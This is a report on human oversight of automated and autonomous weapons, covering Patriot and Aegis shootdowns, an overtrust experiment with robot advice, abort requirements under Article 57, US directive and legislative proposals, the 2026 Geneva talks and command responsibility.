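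The crew had about one minute to decide according to the British inquiry, but less than 10 seconds according to Hawley's 2007 report. The two figures may be measured from different moments. If the shorter one is right, even an operator as fast as the one in the timing examples would have been too late. If the crew had a minute, the failure was mostly due to what they knew and how they had learned to react.

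The inquiry supports the second explanation. It found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did not focus on training them to recognise false alarms. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

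Others had seen the problem before the war. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) notes that tests had shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it. CBS-11 News (2004) reported that friendly aircraft had already appeared as enemy missiles on the radar of a Patriot unit in Jordan, and that nobody had warned other operators. The crew in Kuwait could have stopped the attack by doing nothing, but they had no particular reason to think the symbol might be wrong.

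### The F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army took much of the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be little friendly traffic. Hawley's main criticism is that the automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence what it does.

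After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false report to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead.

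The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that US Central Command gave a different account, in which the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In that account, one battery reported a missile, the command centre agreed, and a second battery then reported one too. Those involved became "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

The second report may have been much weaker evidence than they thought because, as with the two-key rule, both reports could be wrong for the same reason. Ding explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. Two batteries might then report the same false missile because their radars were interfering with each other.

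If Hawley's account is right, the standby rule failed because one command could mean either "prepare" or "fire", depending on a setting that the officer either did not know about or forgot. An Army board later thought there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls that hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

### Iran Air Flight 655

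Operators can also make mistakes by believing something that contradicts the machine's data. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter. They shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis system could fire by itself, but in this case people decided to fire. According to Ding, the official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data showing the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. The crew, however, reported that it was descending towards the ship. About four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

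The early investigations blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously misread evidence that does not fit. Later studies placed more blame on the displays. Aegis did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. The engineer Matt Jaffe had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. A manager objected, partly because screen space was limited and the indicator might give operators too much information.

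Another possible cause is a mix-up of track numbers, the labels that a radar system gives to the objects it follows. Aegis may have given the airliner a new number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. A crew member who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft, which was descending. A third explanation is that someone mistook the falling distance to the airliner for a falling altitude.

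Whichever explanation is right, telling operators to trust machines less would not have saved the airliner, and might have made the crew more likely to dismiss the correct altitude. A governor that compared the crew's claim with the radar data could have flagged the shot as doubtful. But fighters climb too, so the data could not have ruled out an attack, and a crew so sure of one might have used a permissive override to fire anyway.

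### People who gave way to a random robot

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people abandon their own judgment when a machine disagrees. Participants played 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission. In each round, they saw eight grey images of places for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked as enemies and four as civilians. One of the places then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian.

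After the participant answered, a robot that had introduced itself as fallible gave its own answer. The robot's answers were random, so it disagreed with the participant about half the time. The participant could then keep or change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and participants weren't told during the task which answers were right.

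The first experiment had 135 participants and compared a life-sized robot in the room with one projected on a screen. There was no measurable difference between the two. The second had 423 online participants and compared a humanlike robot with two machines that looked less human.

| Result | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot answered | 72.1% | 65.0% |
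| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the second experiment, people who had heard the robot disagree did worse than chance. Participants were more likely to change their answer to match the robot's when they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer despite the robot's disagreement had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Participants showed some caution about killing, since they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

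The participants may have been reasonable to change their answers. In the second experiment they rated the robot's ability well above their own, at 3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale. Suppose someone is right 70 per cent of the time and wrongly believes that the robot is right 85 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, that person should expect the robot to be right in about 71 per cent of disagreements, so changing the answer is sensible given the false belief. The Patriot crews were in a similar position because they had learned to rely on the software but had not learned where it failed.

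The experiments differ from real supervision in important ways. The participants were students and internet users rather than trained operators, and they had to remember a symbol rather than identify a target. They also had to form their own opinion before the robot gave its answer. A weapon's supervisor usually sees the machine's conclusion first, which may make it harder to form an independent view. But a trained operator may have other sensors and reports to check, while the participants had only their memory.

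### Approving each attack or stopping the exceptions

Requiring an operator to approve each attack seems to address inattention, because the weapon doesn't fire if the operator does nothing. To illustrate the benefits and drawbacks, suppose a weapon proposes 100 attacks, 10 of them wrong. Of the attacks they have time to review, the operator stops 70 per cent of the wrong ones and 20 per cent of the right ones, like the fairly reliable operator in the off-switch example.

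| Operator | Approve each attack: wrong / right strikes | Stop by exception: wrong / right strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews 80% of attacks in time | 2.4 / 57.6 | 4.4 / 75.6 |
| Reviews 30% of attacks in time | 0.9 / 21.6 | 7.9 / 84.6 |
| Reviews all, but always accepts the machine's proposal | 10 / 90 | 10 / 90 |

When the operator is slow or distracted, requiring approval prevents more wrong strikes than letting the weapon fire by default, but it also prevents many right ones. That may be a good trade for a weapon that targets vehicles near a town. But if the 90 right strikes are shots at incoming missiles and the operator reviews only 30 per cent in time, about 68 missiles would get through under an approval rule, compared with only about five if the weapon fired by default.

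The last row is more worrying because it shows that requiring human approval does not prevent automation bias. According to the British summary, the Patriot crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado, so a human decision to fire did not protect the aircraft from a false classification. A person also made every final decision in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments.

After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since there is often too little time to ask permission to intercept a ballistic missile. The units launched no more missiles, but Iraq also fired no more for them to intercept, so the episode provides little evidence of how much the rule would have weakened missile defence.

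The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, along with new software, displays and training to make it possible. Hawley agrees that operators should be the real decision-makers, but warns against supervising too closely during a mass missile attack, when people could be overwhelmed. A military force could require operators to approve firing where friendly aircraft are common and, when many missiles are on the way, let the system fire unless an operator stops it. It would then have to make sure everyone knew which rule applied. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready apparently did not know this.

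### Certifying the weapon instead

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, doubts that last-second human control is worth much. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that it requires people to make life-and-death decisions with too little time and too much imperfect information. Even someone paying perfect attention needs about half a second to see a problem and react, not counting time to think.

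One of her examples is from 1994, when American F-15 pilots patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. In another case, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but planners had given the wrong coordinates long before anyone had a chance to abort the strike.

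Cummings would therefore put the main human decisions earlier, in what she calls "meaningful human certification". In the first layer, authorized people certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. In the second, the makers and the armed forces prove by rigorous tests that the weapon can identify that target, and respond to unexpected events, better than people in similar circumstances. She thinks cruise missiles already meet this standard against fixed, well-mapped buildings. In 2019 she judged that systems based on machine learning did not meet it for moving or unexpected targets. If they ever did, she argues, armed forces would be obliged to use them.

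For *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined several shootdowns of civilian and friendly aircraft. As designers gave more tasks to machines, operators went from active control to passive supervision and ended up with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Bode and Watts fear that such roles are quietly becoming the accepted standard for human control of weapons in general.

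They propose restoring real control at the moment of use, which they consider more decisive than control during research and development. They want international law to require three conditions: operators should understand how the system selects targets and what its known weaknesses are, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's decision instead of over-trusting it. Operators should also be able to abort an attack. The crew that shot down the Tornado met none of the three conditions, through little fault of its own.

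The disagreement is partly about whether tests can predict how a weapon will behave in war. Cummings concedes that engineers did not yet know how to test learning systems for every kind of error. Among older systems, Patriot's tests revealed its classification problem, but the Army fielded it without a proper fix. Ding describes a US government review of Aegis trials in which crews could work out the direction, timing and type of the simulated threats beforehand. A certificate protects people only if the tests are realistic and a bad result keeps the weapon out of service.

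The conditions that Bode and Watts propose are hard to meet against the fastest threats. An operator with ten seconds to respond to a ballistic missile may have no time to question anything, and a strict rule could prohibit the automatic defences that Hawley considers necessary against a mass attack. The case for relying on certification is strongest for these defences, especially in airspace closed to friendly aircraft. It is much weaker for a weapon that searches near civilians and can wait for a well-informed operator.

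Armed forces could also certify the weapon and its crew together. According to Hawley's 2007 report, the Army assumed operators would make up for Patriot's known classification errors but never tested whether they could. Such a test would measure how many false targets a trained crew catches using the real displays in the time available. It would show whether the override adds any safety, and for which attacks.

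### What happened when people tried remedies

After the war, the Army tested some changes to Patriot. It installed new software intended to correct many of the problems from 2003, and added a coordination centre at battalion headquarters to give the people who decide whether to fire a better picture of the airspace. The unit in the test trained until the summer of 2006. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test.

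The unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard, so a good design may have failed because its operators were unprepared. That result suggests that new equipment cannot make up for weak training. The Army also added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught operators how to check the software's conclusions. But by 2017 it had not made training substantially longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became fully proficient. Similar errors still occurred in later tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

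In the second experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants changed their identification in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanlike robot and in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. Making the machine seem less human therefore helped only a little. A display that shows why the software reached its conclusion, such as "no IFF answer", might help more, because it would let the operator see which other evidence is independent. The altitude indicator missing from the Vincennes could plausibly have prevented a disaster, but the evidence for this is a reconstruction of one event rather than a comparison between crews.

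The evidence for a forced delay also comes from reconstructing an incident afterward. The British inquiry thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have corrected itself. If the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay might have killed the Patriot crew. A delay helps only if new information is likely to arrive during it.

Giving each operator fewer weapons to watch would leave more time for each attack, which matters most for swarms. It would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew was misled by a single convincing symbol rather than overloaded by many. An extra minute would have helped the crew more if they had also had a working link to headquarters, where someone might have known that a British aircraft was returning.

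## What law and military policy require

An operator who sees in time that an attack would hit civilians may have a legal duty to call it off. The duty comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57(2)(b) obliges attackers to cancel or suspend a strike once any of three things becomes "apparent": the target is not military, it has special protection, as a hospital does, or the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A loitering munition can suspend an attack by pulling up and circling, but most missiles cannot.

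The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol. However, a 2005 ICRC study lists a similar duty under customary law, the rules that arise from what states consistently do and accept as law. The customary rule differs slightly from the treaty clause, which makes no exception. It requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack. Governments generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

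### Whether an attacker needs a weapon with an abort

If a bus stops beside the target after a crew has dropped an unguided bomb, the crew cannot stop the attack. The law does not require the impossible, so it excuses the crew for not aborting at that moment. Armed forces have used shells, bombs and fire-and-forget missiles for decades without treating them as unlawful merely because nobody can call them back. That practice is the main argument against reading a general recall requirement into Article 57.

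The excuse does not cover the earlier choice of weapon. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Suppose a target stands beside a busy road, and a commander has two munitions that differ only in that one has a working data link. Choosing the one without a link for no military reason would probably break this rule. The choice may be lawful if the enemy is jamming the link, or if only the munition without one can destroy the target. The commander would then have to reduce the risk in other ways, such as searching a smaller area or attacking at a quieter hour, and give up the attack if the expected civilian harm was still excessive.

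How much protection an abort adds depends on the length of the flight. Suppose a bus is equally likely to arrive at any moment between release and impact, and an abort takes 17 seconds from start to finish, as in the earlier example of the loitering munition. The share of arrivals that an abort can catch is then

(T − 17) / T,

where T is the flight time in seconds. For a 20-second dive, that is only 15 per cent. For a cruise missile that flies for 2,000 seconds, it is more than 99 per cent, provided that someone is watching the target. The case for a legal duty to choose a weapon with a link is therefore strong for long flights and long searches, but weak for a short dive.

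The protocol has less influence on engineers, who may leave out the abort link years before any attack. Article 36 requires states to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A missile that cannot be aborted would probably pass, because a navy could lawfully use it against warships with no other vessels nearby. An army could then buy only such weapons, leaving its commanders with none they could recall.

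Governments and the ICRC discussed these questions in Geneva in late August and early September 2026. According to an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC said the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. In the ICRC's view, the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. Britain argued that Article 57 requires judgments about expected effects, and that armed forces carry out those judgments through measures that may apply to the weapon, its users or the place where they use it.

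Both readings allow a weapon that nobody can recall, provided its effects are predictable enough. But predictions become less reliable over longer periods. A commander can be fairly sure who will be near a target in 20 seconds, but much less sure who will be in a large search area over the next two hours. Sari's argument that nobody can fully verify a target before the weapon has found it is strongest for these long searches.

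### Who has to notice the mistake

Article 57(2)(b) does not name the person to whom the mistake must be apparent. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol applies the rule above all to the people carrying out the attack. With an autonomous weapon, those people may never see the target.

An analyst at headquarters might see the bus on another drone's video while the operator does not. The customary rule puts the duty on each party to the conflict, so the attacking force could hardly excuse itself by saying that the analyst and the operator belonged to different units. It would have a better defence if the analyst had tried to warn the operator but enemy jamming had blocked the message.

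The law is less clear when only the weapon's sensors have detected the bus. On a narrow reading, nothing is apparent until a person knows it, because the law of war binds people and states, not machines. A force could then reduce its duties by cutting the link, since its people would know less. Other parts of Article 57 limit this loophole by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets and to take constant care to spare civilians. Deliberately staying ignorant is hard to reconcile with those duties.

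Engineers could also carry out part of the duty in advance. If a munition's software can recognise a bus, programming it to break off the dive may be a feasible precaution. An onboard governor could repeat its checks until the munition can no longer turn away. This would need no radio link, but it would protect only the people and objects that the engineers anticipated and the sensors recognised.

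The word "apparent" also leaves unclear whether evidence counts if people have it but misread it. The Aegis system on the Vincennes had accurate data showing that the airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending. They had no duty to stop if the test is what they actually believed, but may have had one if the test is what a reasonable crew would have understood. A test of actual belief would excuse even a careless crew, whereas a reasonableness test gives armed forces a reason to improve their displays and training.

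When a swarm strikes, it can be unclear what counts as one attack. Suppose ten munitions are diving at ten military vehicles, and a bus stops beside one of them. If the swarm is making a single attack, the commander may weigh the harm to the passengers against the value of destroying all ten vehicles. If it is making ten attacks, only the value of destroying the vehicle beside the bus counts. Several countries, including Britain, declared when they joined the protocol that they would assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. That does not help a commander if one munition is diving at an ambulance, which is not a lawful target however valuable the other nine strikes are.

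### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that this phrase has no formal definition and does not require constant control. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording is deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the situation.

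Three provisions of the directive deal with stopping a weapon:

- **Limits on the attack.** Tests and training must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".
- **Deactivation.** The controls must give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.
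- **The "governable" principle.** The department must design its AI so that it has "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

None of these clearly guarantees an abort. A weapon without a radio could satisfy the rule on limits by destroying itself when its search time runs out. The rule on deactivation sets no deadline, so it might cover an operator who can switch off the launcher but not the missile already in flight. The governable principle applies only to AI, which a weapon like the Harpy does not need. "Deployed systems" could also mean either each weapon in the air or a type of weapon that the department can withdraw from service.

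The bus example shows how these rules differ from the duty in Article 57. When the bus pulls up, the munition diving at a military vehicle is working as intended, within its set area and time. The three provisions would not necessarily make it stop. The directive separately requires operators to follow the law of war, but that requirement does not give them a way to send the munition a command.

Just Security gives an example in which the weapon's limits become unclear. An army brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the commander intended to attack that formation, the drones should arguably stop or ask for new instructions. If the commander intended to destroy those tanks wherever they went, the drones could hunt for them one by one and might attack others by mistake. Under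 the directive, the answer depends on how precisely the commander stated the intention.

The directive also requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before the armed forces field them. A supervised weapon that defends a base, ship or vehicle against a sudden or massive attack is exempt from this review if it targets objects rather than people. The ability to stop a weapon therefore helps it qualify for an exemption, but the directive does not require that ability in every autonomous weapon, so the officials could in principle approve one that nobody can recall.

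The directive does not cover mines or cyber tools. Mines have their own treaty rules, including the timers described earlier. Excluding cyber tools leaves a larger gap, because a program that spreads between computers may be hard to call back and may reach civilian systems. The law of war still applies if such a program amounts to an attack.

### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump ordered a new version on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Defense Department 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. The department does not appear to have published one by early December.

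The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but also requires the AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when necessary. Read strictly, this standard is more demanding than the directive's, since nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has cut its radio link. The department could instead read "system" as the whole fleet and make corrections after each mission. The new directive would have to specify which reading applies to a weapon in flight.

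The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or enemy can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which American forces depend. This follows the argument the Pentagon made in its dispute with Anthropic. The requirement rules out a stop switch controlled by the supplier, but the operator could still have one.

### The Senate committee's rules

Five days after the president's order, a Senate committee finished its own proposal for the annual defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a framework that largely supports autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of them, but with more detailed conditions than the 2023 directive. They include:

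- supervision by human operators;
- methods for intervention or termination;
- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

This text comes closest among the American ones to requiring a stop override for every autonomous weapon, since supervision is of little use if the supervisor cannot act. But the phrase "intervention or termination" is open to argument, because a manufacturer could present a self-destruct timer as a method of termination. An operator who can take manual control to stop a strike might also use it to fire after the governor has blocked a strike, unless engineers keep the two functions separate.

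The committee also proposed an incident repository to collect reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. With a shared record, the Patriot crew in Kuwait that shot down the Tornado might have received a warning from the Patriot unit in Jordan. The repository could also show how often operators use a stop override correctly, if units report the attacks they stopped as well as those they failed to stop.

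The Pentagon's office for operational testing would check that the weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. Liang notes that the Pentagon's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which would make the task harder. The House committee's less detailed version required the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but left more of the decisions to the Pentagon.

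None of this was law by 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the bill. The House version, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes sections on standards for autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had released different versions. The June framework does not bind the Pentagon until the bill becomes law.

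### Judgment before activation

Some military writers think this focus on intervention is a mistake. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, published by the US Army War College, argues that the department should define what people have to decide and check before an operator activates a weapon, rather than fixate on what the operator can do afterward. Deveraux considers the phrases "in the loop" and "out of the loop" misleading, because people always design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it.

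He finds that Directive 3000.09 has detailed rules for developing autonomous weapons but few for using them, and proposes four pillars to fill the gap.

| Pillar | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Certification | Special training for the people who plan attacks with autonomous weapons or launch them, under one organisation responsible for the subject |
| Authority | A trained staff completes the normal planning for a lawful attack before a commander approves the launch |
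| Restrictions | Limits on targets and situations, with a checklist for adding limits that suit the mission |
| Accountability | Reports and investigations after unintended attacks, and possibly a database of mishaps like the one for aviation safety |

Under the second pillar, good planning would satisfy the requirement for human judgment, as it does for other destructive munitions. Deveraux also warns against reserving the decision for officers more senior than necessary. He tests the framework on three kinds of mission: hunting important targets, defending against missiles, and denying ground to an enemy, which armies have traditionally done with mines. For each, he cites earlier weapons that did part of the job without direct human supervision.

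The argument is strongest where an operator could not usefully intervene. An officer who has ten seconds to judge an incoming missile depends almost entirely on decisions that other people made earlier about training, software and airspace. The Patriot inquiries support this, because most of the causes they identified existed before the crews saw anything on their screens. A pre-launch checklist could also cover whether the weapon can be aborted, how long the abort window is and what the weapon will do by default if it loses its communications link. The framework could therefore include a stop override, although Deveraux does not make it the test of human judgment.

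Article 57(2)(b) is the most direct objection. It applies to facts that become apparent during an attack, and planning cannot discharge a duty that arises later. Amoroso and Tamburrini's objection to long searches rests on the same problem. Even a perfect planning process could approve an attack on a vehicle at noon without accounting for a bus that arrives at one o'clock.

By Deveraux's reasoning, a human is always in control of a mine, because people design it, choose where to lay it and decide when. Governments nevertheless agreed that this control was not enough for mines scattered from a distance, and required timers to limit what happens after people have left. Mines are therefore a precedent for accepting weapons that operate without supervision, but also for requiring limits that work after activation.

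Accountability is another difficulty, because investigators need evidence of what the weapon detected and why it fired. A drone that has cut its link and destroyed itself may leave very little, so the fourth pillar works best with a connection or onboard record, which the framework does not require. This objection is weaker if the weapon stores its data where investigators can recover it.

### The Geneva talks

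Governments have discussed international rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts worked on a draft that its chair revised repeatedly.

The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) recommended "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should ensure this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, among other measures. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The draft did not define "timely". For the loitering munition in the earlier example, a command to deactivate it would have to arrive within the first 16 seconds of its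 20-second dive.

The "and/or" wording means a self-destruct mechanism could replace the human command. A weapon used near civilians would be safer with both, because a timer would not respond to the bus and a command might not get through.

The wording was still changing at the final session in 2026. Proposed edits, which Singapore's delegate associated with Ireland, called for people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

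That objection is persuasive if the proposal requires that a person be able to intervene in every shot, but less so if the person only needs to be able to halt the weapon before the next one. The operator of a ship's gun cannot recall its rounds but can stop it from firing at another target. A person can also keep the ability to intervene without using it constantly.

Israel's delegates preferred "control and human judgment" to "human judgment and control", because the second phrase might suggest that people must control the weapon while it operates. They argued that people can exercise judgment through the design, the mission plan and the decision to activate. Canada was willing to accept direct or indirect control, before or during an attack, and did not regard the listed measures as obligations that must all be met. The ICRC considered all the measures necessary and already a minimum.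 It noted that some of them only require users to be able to do certain things, such as limit the weapon's effects.

The group chose the phrase "control and human judgment". Before the group adopted the report, Turkey stated for the record that it understood the phrase not to require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September.

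At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that states should choose their own forms of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, but it still wanted to base a treaty on the result. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) took a similar view.

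The ICRC (2026) had asked for more in a working paper for the final session, which called for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule limiting the others to "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as tanks. A school from which soldiers fire rockets is a military objective only because of its use, and becomes a civilian object again when they leave. The ICRC argued in Geneva that an autonomous weapon limited to military objectives by nature is much less likely to hit something that has regained its protection.

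This rule would reduce the need to abort strikes but not eliminate it. A tank is still a tank after a two-hour search, so the weapon's information about it goes out of date more slowly. But the tank can drive into a crowded street, and then a person or a system has to notice the civilians and stop the strike. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC therefore also recommended effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation.

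The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reported that the United States, Russia and other military powers had blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia considered the existing law sufficient. The conference told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

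The Swiss president of the conference called the decision a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The campaign Stop Killer Robots, which had counted 98 states supporting or open to a binding instrument, called the decision diluted. The word "elaborate" may make drafting easier, because countries that oppose a treaty can discuss the details without accepting one. It also means that an agreed requirement for a stop override could still end up as advice.

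### Whether a human must be able to stop an activated weapon

The texts give different answers, and only some of them have legal force.

| Text | Force | Must a human be able to stop the weapon after activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 of Additional Protocol I | Binds the countries that joined; similar customary duties apply more widely | Not always, but people must stop an unlawful attack if they can, and choose weapons with care |
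| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binds the US military as internal policy | Not always, because the weapon may end the attack by itself |
| Presidential memorandum (June 2026) | Binds US agencies, which have to write the detailed rules | Probably, if "controllable" applies to each weapon in flight |
| Senate committee text (June 2026) | Not law | Probably, because it requires supervision and a method of intervention or termination |
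| Deveraux's framework | A proposal | No, if people exercised proper judgment before launch |
| Geneva draft (December 2025) | Not binding and not the final wording | Not necessarily, because self-destruction may be enough |
| ICRC position | A proposal for a treaty | It recommends timely deactivation, but sees the legal requirement as control over effects |

According to Kokhanovskyy, ten Ukrainian drones cut their link before searching for targets. They would be a test case for most of these answers. Suppose a similar drone also destroys itself after 20 minutes.

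Article 57 would not prohibit the drone outright. Its legality would depend on whether civilians were likely to be in the area and whether its users could feasibly use a weapon that they could recall instead. Under the 2023 directive, American officials might approve the drone because the timer limits its attack, although they would have to explain how a drone without a receiver is "governable". The timer would satisfy the Geneva draft in place of a human command. The Senate committee's text would probably exclude the drone, since nobody could supervise it after the link was cut.

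The ICRC would ban an autonomous weapon that targeted soldiers, even if it had a perfect radio link and an attentive operator. The lack of a radio link would be much easier to defend if the weapon targeted only tanks on an otherwise empty battlefield.

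## The commander's responsibility and dilemmas

When an autonomous weapon kills civilians, a prosecutor can pursue its commander in two ways. Direct liability covers something the commander did, such as ordering an attack on a village, while command responsibility covers failing to deal with crimes by people under the commander's control. Arguments about autonomous weapons often mix the two. A commander can be directly liable for using a weapon to commit a crime, but command responsibility depends on a crime by a subordinate, and it is hard to see how a weapon could commit one.

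### What a prosecutor has to prove

Under *Article 86* of Additional Protocol I (ICRC, 1977), superiors can share responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they failed to take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it when they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent such breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them.

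Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, turns this into a rule for trials. Once a subordinate has committed a crime, the prosecutor must prove three things about a military commander:

- The commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime.
- The commander knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it for investigation.

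The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* explains that control depends on a real ability to prevent and punish, whatever the commander's formal rank. Courts cannot presume that a commander knew, although one who failed to stay informed may still be liable. According to a tribunal ruling quoted by the Case Matrix Network, a commander who knew a crime was coming and did nothing cannot make up for that failure by punishing the soldiers afterward. The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court, but a similar rule of customary law applies more widely.

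### Why a machine is not a subordinate

The table compares a soldier with an autonomous weapon on each point.

| Element | Soldier | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Crime by a subordinate | A soldier can intend to kill civilians | The weapon has no guilty mind, so its strike is not a crime by itself |
| Control | Orders, training and discipline | Settings before launch and, if the link works, a stop override |
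| Knowledge | Reports of threats or earlier crimes | Test results, fault reports and earlier strikes |
| Prevention | Forbid the act or remove the soldier | Change the settings, or stop or withdraw the weapon |
| Punishment | Discipline or trial | None, though engineers can repair or scrap the weapon |

The requirements of control, knowledge and prevention apply fairly well to autonomous weapons. A commander with a working link to a weapon may even be able to stop it more reliably than they could stop a platoon on the other side of a mountain. But command responsibility requires a crime by someone else, and a machine cannot commit one. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) finds that nearly all scholars accept this. He names two exceptions, Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who think an autonomous weapon can act with a guilty mind.

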